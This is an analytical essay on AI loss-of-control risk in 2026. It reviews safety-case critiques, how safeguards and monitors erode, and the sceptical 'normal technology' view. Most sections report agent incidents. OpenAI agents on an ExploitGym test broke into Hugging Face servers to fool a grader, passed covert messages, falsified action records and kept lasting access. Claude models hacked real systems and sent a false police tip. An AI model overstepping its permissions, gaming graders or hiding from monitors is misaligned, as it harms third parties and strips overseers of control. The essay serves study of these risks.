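His sharpest objection is to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if something went wrong. During one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. The models weren't doing ordinary coding work, but the failure to notice still counts against an argument that relies so heavily on nobody having seen a problem.

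Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's threat model is too narrow, because it covers deliberate harm but excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He points out that OpenAI's agents corrupted part of the company's training process this year as a side effect of pursuing another goal. He seems right about this, since a safety test weakened by accident is just as misleading as one weakened on purpose.

Questions also remain about the safeguards. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's October review of the August argument for Anthropic's admission that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

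"Low" still seems a reasonable rating for the models that Anthropic assessed. But the rating depends mostly on the models being bad at hiding, a limit that could disappear as their abilities improve. Evidence that the models had good goals would be more durable, but the August case contains less of it.

### How working safeguards can wear out

Control could also weaken even if every agent is honest and every safeguard works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues studied this possibility by applying methods developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company with an internal coding agent.

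In one reported pattern, several safeguards loosen together. Managers grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. Somebody deletes a monitoring rule because it has never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows, so reviewers have less time for each. Every decision is sensible on its own, but all of them reduce the company's control.

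When several safeguards weaken, the combined effect can be much larger than the change in any one of them. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If each misses 30%, 27 in a thousand do. A company that examined one safeguard at a time would see that safeguard's miss rate triple, but could easily overlook the 27-fold rise in problems that get past all three.

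A new model can suddenly create a similar gap because the monitors are still tuned to the old model's behavior. This could happen whenever a company gives its engineers a model before testing is finished.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how an agent's own work can become the standard for judging it. The agent reads the existing code before writing more, and after some months it has written much of that code, along with the tests and documentation. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of error, its tests will tend to miss that error too.

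Human review has a related weakness, because the reviewer reads an agent's change together with the agent's explanation of it. Even a careful reviewer may then check that the code does what the explanation describes, without asking what else it does. An explanation such as "removes slow, redundant cases" would make the weakened safety test look like routine cleanup. A company could reduce this problem by having the reviewer examine the code before reading the explanation, though this would make review slower.

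The monitors may warn the reviewer too late. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that runs after a session ends, so a warning can arrive after somebody has merged the code. The company then has to find and undo the change and any work that depended on it.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these patterns occurs at a real company. They decline to estimate how likely each one is, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have found different hazards. In their analysis of gradual decline, they also assume that nobody is trying to evade the safeguards, so the analysis covers carelessness better than sabotage. It is useful in practice because it suggests what to measure, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, or changes per reviewer. A company could collect these figures without solving any problem in AI alignment.

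They also looked for the people responsible for each safeguard. In the published policies, they found someone with authority to widen an agent's deployment before an audit. The policies also mention a power to pause or restrict an agent, but they don't identify who holds it. Companies may well have given someone that power without announcing it. Pistillo and colleagues found a similar gap in what companies say about the decisions that agents must never make. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take over more of its research, but it has not said which ones.

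## What did the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems when they couldn't finish a task by permitted means, and the agents' developers sometimes took weeks or months to notice. In the largest case, many agents wrote that they were going beyond their assignment and carried on anyway. There is much less evidence that any agent wanted power for its own sake, or would have tried to keep it after its task ended.

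### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

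OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what about 1,200 of the agents did instead (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't lead to the flag. They found a way to leave each other messages and, within hours, a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI had not set up a check of the agents' transcripts for cheating. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating.

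The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. On 10 July, one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents hoped to find records there that showed how the grading worked. By the next afternoon, about 700 had joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

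OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the grader in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30%. The two accounts differ on the main motive, but in both the agents wanted a passing score.

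The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its own research computers. It connected this activity with the Hugging Face attack the next day and blocked the test, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model.

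OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, a security tool flagged agents' activity during an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software store. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed the tests two days later, but the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't realise that agents had been communicating.

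### Anthropic's incidents and an email script

The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Between July and September it disclosed four break-ins, all during security exercises by the same contractor. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity guardrails. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases on live websites. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. SC Media, Search Engine Journal and the Hindustan Times give the details.

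| Agent | Task | Safeguards off? | Harm | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Exploit a known flaw in test software | Yes | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Security exercise; it had accidentally broken the target | Yes | Took over an outsider's machine and viewed one person's data | Took the machine for part of the exercise |
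| Claude Opus 4.7 | Break into a fictional chat application | Yes | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Anthropic research model | Security exercise; the target had shut down | Yes | Broke into neighbouring systems and downloaded files | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Security exercise | Yes | Published a malicious package, installed 15 times, and entered a company's database | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
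| Several Claude models | Mostly test tasks on public websites | Not reported | False police tip, unwanted forms, paid data taken without payment | Persistence |
| OpenAI agent, disclosed in November | Not reported | Not reported | None, as it never ran the scripts | Perhaps a side effect of training it to resist malicious instructions |

Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean that a model explained away evidence that it was dealing with real systems. Its best evidence comes from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. During the task, the model treated 1% of the results it received as signs of a real system and 72% as simulated, and did not address the question for the rest. Anthropic then showed the same results to fresh copies of the model that had not been given the task, and they judged 79% to be real. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but did so far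 less often when it was pursuing a goal. When Anthropic told it directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never repeated the attack.

The misconfiguration that let the models reach the internet does not explain what they did there. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four runs of its exercise. In follow-up tests, it acknowledged that the environment was real 89% of the time, but claimed to have permission 75% of the time. The research model stopped once it recognised a real company's name, so the behaviour was not inevitable.

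The website cases did less damage, but they happened during less hostile work. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a tip from an invented witness about an unsolved homicide. The department's system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

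There are probably more cases. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that another group of researchers found what were probably OpenAI agents using a German website as a message board from May onwards. The researchers think OpenAI knew and did not disclose it, and the company did not answer NPR's questions about it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, the highest rate it had recorded. But it tracks reported incidents, and people report more of them when the subject is in the news.

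### Was any of this ordinary software work?

Most of the unauthorised actions did not happen during software development. All five break-ins in the table began with an instruction to hack something. Attacking a real machine is a small step for an agent that is already attacking a test machine, whereas an agent repairing a payment form would first have to turn to hacking. The website tasks were not software development either. In the case closest to everyday use, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying, using an access token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. The email scripts are impossible to classify without knowing what the agent was supposed to be doing.

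OpenAI's training records provide better evidence about coding. On 8 May, an agent needed files it couldn't open to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through to the internet to get them. Five days later, an agent looking for a missing protein database used an exposed Hugging Face credential. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded it for the result.

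Recreating a library is ordinary programming. OpenAI also found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The habit therefore seems to have developed partly on everyday tasks before it appeared in the security test. Commercial agents also face impossible tasks, such as a repair that needs a password nobody has supplied.

There are good reasons to expect much less of this from commercial coding agents. OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers get. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, and "could" suggests that it is the best case. Customers' agents also have smaller budgets, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board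 the longer they could work. A commercial agent can also usually tell its user that it is stuck. One of the July agents considered reporting a breach but noted that it had no user to tell.

Even if production settings make attacks a hundred times rarer, some may still happen, because companies use coding agents so much. Suppose one in 100 agents given an impossible task would attack an outside system under test conditions, and one in 10,000 would under production settings. If a popular product's agents were given impossible tasks a million times a year, they would carry out about 100 attacks.

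Small break-ins by commercial agents therefore seem likely to happen occasionally. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents seems much less likely in an ordinary company, because few would run thousands of agents for days in one shared environment. AI companies do, and OpenAI says its research often runs without the safeguards it uses in products. The July attack is therefore better evidence about the risks of agents used inside AI companies than about the risks to a business like the shop with the faulty payment form.

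### Early losses of control?

Cotra thinks the attack was a large step towards catastrophe. In a passage NPR quotes, she wrote that compared with incidents from six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she has in mind begins inside an AI company, where agents set up a lasting rogue deployment and draw later models into it. She expects agents to be able to take that first step within about six months.

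The behaviour has become more serious since those earlier incidents. A typical reward hack used to involve one agent editing a test, whereas these agents divided up the work, passed notes to successors and practised falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, though the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were all small trials. But "50% of the way" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring how close a takeover is, and the remaining half may be much harder. A lasting rogue deployment would depend on hiding from people, and the July agents' attempts to do so were rare and weak. Cotra worries that they might easily have tried harder if they had expected a person to check their work.

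*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, by Digital Spirits, argues, however, that little about the hack was new. That is a fair description of the cheating, but less so of the cooperation, which surprised even people who have worried about AI for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR he would have expected the agents to be more selfish and to inform on each other. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

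Russell calls this a loss of control mainly because of events at OpenAI itself, where he says agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI describes a narrower incident, in which agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and access to credentials for several other services. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not cover that episode, so outsiders have little basis for deciding between the two descriptions.

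Either version meets the UN panel's definition, because OpenAI was not constraining its agents for more than a week. But it stopped the test within about a day of the alert on 19 July, so its main failure was that it didn't notice sooner. The harm also falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that "catastrophic" implies. NPR reports that the incidents don't even meet the threshold at which California requires a company to report a critical incident.

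### Is overreach the same as power-seeking?

Another reading is that the agents were only trying too hard to do what their developers had asked. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said its models had acted to solve the evaluation, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) still calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

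The reading is right about the motive but overstates the contrast. Instrumental convergence doesn't assume that an AI wants power for its own sake, and these agents sought access because it helped with another goal. Of the 100 in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure beyond what their task required.

The incident doesn't show the next step in Carlsmith's argument, in which agents defend and extend their power against people who try to take it away. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents told the others or waited. But access did outlast the agents that gained it, whether or not any of them intended this. In June, an agent used administrator access to create a lasting user account in OpenAI's internal software store, and on 19 July agents running on a different model regained administrator access by using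 material that earlier agents had left behind.

Several agents risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments that could crash their run, because the result might help others cheat. "Trying too hard at the task" doesn't explain this either, nor does self-preservation. Some had little to lose because they had already concluded that they would fail their own task, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. A habit of helping other agents seems a better explanation than loyalty to a collective, although the agents themselves used the word "collective".

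Attempts to mine cryptocurrency look more like power-seeking, since money would not obviously help with a task. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, noticed such attempts in December 2025. The article leaves out what the agents' task was and why they made the attempts, so this case is weak evidence of power-seeking.

### Lessons from research on apes

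Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming risks repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1970s. Some of those researchers reported remarkable successes, but Summerfield and colleagues say the field relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and worked without a clear theory. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or naming the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to test stated hypotheses and use proper comparisons.

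The 2026 incidents avoid one weakness of laboratory studies, because nobody designed them to make a model misbehave. But they produced many anecdotes that are easy to over-interpret. An agent that greets a message board with "OH MY GOD!" seems excited, and one that gives up its run for the others seems noble. A language model has learned from human writing how people express excitement and nobility, so its words are weak evidence that it has anything like either. It is easier to defend saying that the agents believed a grader would read their transcripts, because that explains why they spent days learning to falsify them.

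Wijk and colleagues also gave counts, which are clearly better evidence than anecdotes. But the counts have a serious weakness, because the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it lied. The percentages for motives are therefore much less reliable than the number of messages, which is fairly reliable.

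OpenAI's data allow a useful comparison. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. If the agents had a general appetite for access, one would expect those with solvable tasks to take part more often. The comparison isn't perfect, because agents with solvable tasks finished sooner and had less time to find the board. It still suggests that being stuck was an important cause.

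Anthropic's reruns come closest to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, since they change one thing and measure the effect. They support the explanation that Mythos 5 had misjudged its situation, because a plain statement of the facts stopped the attack. That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, many of which had already recognised that Hugging Face was real and out of bounds. One noted that its user had authorised only the test server. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

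### What would separate the readings?

It would be most informative to see what an agent does with its access after it has a passing score. An agent that overreached only to complete the task should stop using the access, while one that wanted power more generally should keep it and perhaps hide it. The July attack can't settle this, because so many agents stopped abruptly before they had finished. Researchers could test it in a sealed copy of the environment by awarding the score early and letting the agents continue.

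OpenAI thinks that impossible tasks and rewards for unauthorised probing taught its models this behaviour. Removing both from training would help to test that explanation. If the behaviour then disappears, even in unfamiliar settings, the models had probably learned a bad habit. If the retrained models find new ways to gain access that their training never rewarded, Cotra's and Russell's concern becomes much more persuasive.

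Someone other than the developer should examine the results. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research told NPR that the public now depends on AI companies to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that in recent incidents they have done neither. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want to know, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the July investigation. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins.

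A much simpler experiment would be enough for commercial coding. Researchers could give agents a few thousand ordinary repairs, with the same safeguards that customers have, and make some of the repairs impossible by withholding a file or a password. They could then count how often an agent reports the problem and how often it takes a credential that doesn't belong to it.

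## What do those who reject the catastrophic arguments say?

Critics don't accept that the break-ins by AI agents into other companies' systems in 2026 were steps towards catastrophe, though few deny that they happened. Some expect society to adjust to AI as it adjusted to electricity. Others doubt that present methods can produce the systems that Carlsmith or Yudkowsky and Soares describe, or think developers can keep such systems limited and readable. Still others object that nobody can test the arguments, or that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing.

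### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, able to act on its own and perhaps become superintelligent.

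Those who reject the catastrophic arguments expect AI to change society over decades, because an invention has to pass through several stages before it has large effects. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates the stages with programming. Models improve quickly, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, and programmers learn by trial and error how to use those products well. The last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, has barely started even in software. Narayanan compares this with the switch from steam to electricity in factories. One large steam engine had driven every machine through gears and belts, and owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. It took 40 years to redesign factories to take advantage of electricity's ability to go wherever a machine needs it, and the change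 also required new labour laws and new ways of training workers.

A slow transformation gives people time to notice problems, pass laws and decide how much power to give AI, however capable it is. A system might be able to run a company, but people don't have to let it. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. His view is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but he is much more hopeful that people will refuse to give AI that much power.

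In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favor responding to misuse by making society resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They think it would be harder to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading than it is with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. Their precedents for resilience include the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. Years before language models, fuzzers could find flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them. They became a standard tool for defenders, who have better access than attackers to the systems they are testing.

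The same essay concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow stages of adoption that protect a lawyer's job don't protect a hospital from a hacker. The case against catastrophic misuse therefore has to rest on resilience, which may well be better than prevention, but only once someone has funded it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build it.

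Slow adoption does not protect against risks inside an AI company, because the company can start using a model as soon as training ends. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

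They still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. A similar idea is popular outside universities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) reconstructs three common objections, including that people will have many checkpoints at which to intervene before AI could threaten humanity.

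Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and act. The record of the July attack is mixed, since OpenAI's staff saw warnings in June and early July but let the tests continue. Agents that were better at hiding would also give fewer warnings. The continuity hypothesis is therefore much less reassuring about the deliberate concealment that worries Carlsmith than about behaviour that agents can't conceal.

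*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the view for treating AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. By September the two sides were closer than this criticism suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't consider the control of AI agents a solved problem, and they want more research on it. They differ from many safety researchers mainly in their priorities. They would spend additional money on control before alignment, and would address specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential existential threat.

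### Is programming an exception?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that agents have not quickly transformed software work. They are responding to the fact that programmers took up agents very quickly, which looks like a counterexample to a theory of slow adoption. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for the software. Agents now do much of the execution, but people still do most of the rest. In one study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

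Narayanan estimates in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that each of the three parts takes up about a third of the work. If agents made execution eight times faster and changed nothing else, a team would finish

1 / (2/3 + 1/24) ≈ 1.41 times as much work.

If deciding, executing and delivering each take a third of the time, even instantaneous execution would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. The observed 30% gain is roughly what one would expect, although eight times as many lines of code doesn't mean that the coding went eight times faster. If the division into thirds is right, better models will add little until they can also take over deciding and delivering.

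Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most other professions will change more slowly than software, which has very few regulatory barriers. This seems a reasonable inference about jobs. Software is also unusual because an agent can often test its work in seconds and undo a mistake, and neither is true of surgery. How quickly programmers adopted agents is therefore a poor guide to how soon hospitals or courts will hand over their decisions to AI.

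Several of the catastrophic arguments, however, depend on the special case of software. Much of AI research is software work, and so is hacking. An AI company could lose control of its agents, or an attacker could disable a hospital's computers, while the rest of the economy was changing slowly. The normal-technology view is most reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which requires many institutions to adopt AI, and least reassuring about a rogue deployment inside the company that built the model.

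Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, objected that although present companies need a person to blame when something goes wrong, new ones might organise themselves around AI from the start and replace much of the human judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms, and that liability law already does much of this. Coding agents don't test this prediction about politics, because few laws require a person to check ordinary software.

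Narayanan and Kapoor also regard the database deletions as "man bites dog" stories, which attract attention because they are unusual. They may be right that such deletions are rare, but loose supervision doesn't seem to be. Many Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, though this doesn't show how many could damage anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor call the shortage of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps.

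### Can present methods reach general intelligence?

Other critics think AI companies are not close to building anything that could overpower humanity. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will invent the missing ideas themselves as a rehash of Good's 1965 speculation.

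Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn enough about the physical world to reason and plan as people do. Marcus has long made a related argument, and he sees coding agents' failure to follow rules as evidence of the same weakness.

Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could use it for those. Or it might have an unpredictable 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it almost useless without supervision.

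The unpredictable failures that put businesses off using an agent are less of a handicap for an attacker, so they may offer potential victims little protection. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If it can make ten independent attempts unnoticed, its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An agent that always failed at the same step would gain nothing from trying again.

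Narayanan also doubts that AI is close to human creativity. He suspects that people keep improving their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, sometimes overnight, and that current AI systems can't. He calls this a hypothesis that needs testing, and his team has begun to study whether AI can do research. The team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that researchers have solved but whose solution is unpublished, so the agents can't look it up. Those researchers then judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues reported two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases prove little, though they fit METR's finding that agents have weak strategic judgement.

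The results from 2026 give less support to sceptics who expected progress to stall. METR's time horizons kept growing, and two models broke into the Zero Energy network, which AISI had expected to withstand them. A sceptic can answer that programming and hacking are checkable tasks, on which machines should improve fastest. That answer is consistent with Narayanan's account, but it isn't very reassuring, because disabling a power grid takes hacking skill more than original thinking.

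The objection therefore works better against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about superintelligence, than against Carlsmith. The systems he worries about need to outperform the best humans at only some tasks, such as hacking, and might have serious weaknesses at others.

The objection is partly about timing, even as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. LeCun thinks other methods could eventually produce human-level AI, so if he is right, the danger would come later and from a different kind of system. More time would be very useful, but some of today's safety research might not apply to that system. Coding agents could shorten the wait by letting researchers test more of their ideas, even if the agents had no original ideas themselves.

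Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could invalidate his framework, but he doesn't think it would lead automatically to superintelligence. Automated research might make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. Even a superintelligence couldn't forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and new medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of trials. These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would quickly cure every disease, but weaker reasons to think it would be harmless, because a hostile system would only have to outperform the people trying to stop it.

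### Bounded services and readable agents

Developers might also get the benefits of very capable AI without building the sort of agent Carlsmith fears. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could do everything a superintelligence could. Each service would do a defined job with limited time and resources. One might design circuits while another developed new services. None would need long-term goals of its own.

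Coding agents resemble these services in some ways. A typical agent receives a task, works for minutes or hours, submits a change and stops. But the same general model usually does all the tasks, and customers pay for autonomy, which means longer jobs with fewer interruptions. A company that tightly limits each job may lose business to one that lets its agent run overnight.

Separate agents can also start working together, as they did in the July attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to do one task alone, which is fairly close to Drexler's design. A defender of Drexler could fairly reply that OpenAI failed to enforce the limits, and that better security would have stopped this. But dividing the work among agents doesn't keep them separate, and somebody has to maintain the barriers as the agents improve.

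Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents make catastrophe less likely. A language agent combines a language model with a program that stores the agent's goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences. They say such an agent is less likely to learn the wrong goal, because a person can write the goal down instead of trying to express it through rewards, and that people can read the agent's plans.

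Today's coding agents are close to what they had in mind, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Many of the July agents wrote plainly that they were exceeding their assignment, and METR's exercise inside Anthropic suggested that monitors work much better when they can read an attacker's plans.

But an agent's behavior depends on its training as well as its written goal. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach the underlying model to follow its grader. Training can also make the written record less useful. One of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained sometimes cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

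Readable plans also protect people only if someone reads them in time, and OpenAI didn't notice the July agents' messages until after the attack. Reading takes time that customers and AI companies would rather save. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini seem right that language agents can be safer than systems whose plans nobody can read, but commercial pressure may reduce that advantage.

### Arguments that nobody can test

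Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is the best-known version of the objection that the catastrophic arguments are untestable. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for coding agents, and they open by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. They target Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they consider it the closest thing to a standard statement of the case. In their view, the book lacks the evidence that such a title calls for.

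The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar point about numerical estimates. It contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before six. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone the way anyone could check Graunt's figure, by redoing the sums from the same records.

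People tend to judge an estimate by who made it when nobody can check it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists treat AI developers as the natural authorities on this question and give critics much less attention. This is a good reason not to defer to the developers' numbers, but it doesn't give us reason to think the danger is small. Some of those who warn of it, such as Russell, don't work for AI companies.

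A common reply to the charge that the catastrophic arguments can't be tested is that it applies to both sides. Suppose two engineers agree that a reservoir will be full by spring, but one expects the dam to burst and the other expects it to hold. Measuring the water level in January won't settle their disagreement. The first engineer's prediction is no less testable than the second's, and the lack of an early test is not evidence that the dam is safe.

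This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify confidence. An engineer who claimed to be almost certain that the dam would burst would need to give a strong reason, such as a calculation that others could check. Untestability is therefore a more serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of extinction, than for Carlsmith, whose estimate is much lower and openly tentative.

Coding agents make some of the earlier steps in the argument testable, such as whether training rewards cheating and whether agents seek access that nobody gave them. 80,000 Hours, which has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that reality is now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical. This is fair for those two steps, but the incidents have not tested whether agents would defend their power against determined people, let alone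 whether they would win.

A test is useful only if its result could count against the theory. Some people who expect models to scheme could treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign that the model is hiding something. Then no record of coding work, however long and clean, could change their minds. They can avoid this by saying in advance what would reassure them, such as more capable agents rarely exceeding their permissions when given impossible tasks in unfamiliar settings.

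Barnett and colleagues also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training with evolution, which favoured genes that helped people reproduce but led to people who use contraception. They argue that training adjusts a network's individual parameters, whereas evolution selects much more coarsely among genomes. Training does allow finer control, but that control is only as good as the signal that guides it. If a training program rewards passing tests, it will reinforce a cheat that passes them as precisely as a real solution.

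They also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try, because developers have made successive models safer by learning from earlier ones. Replit's separate databases and Anthropic's inoculation prompting are examples from work on coding agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even after practice on weak systems, there will still be a first encounter with one strong enough to defeat humanity. Both points can be true. How much the practice helps depends on how closely the strong system resembles the weak ones, which nobody has measured.

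### Distraction from present harms

Some critics object less to the arguments than to their effects. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* favours government standards and testing for advanced AI, but warns that frightening stories about extinction may drown out sober discussion of these measures. This is one of three objections that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. It assumes that attention is limited and that concern about extinction diverts it from harms that deserve it more, such as biased decisions.

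Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

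This is good evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how charities divide their money, where one cause can more easily displace another. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk about something else, but it wouldn't make catastrophe less likely.

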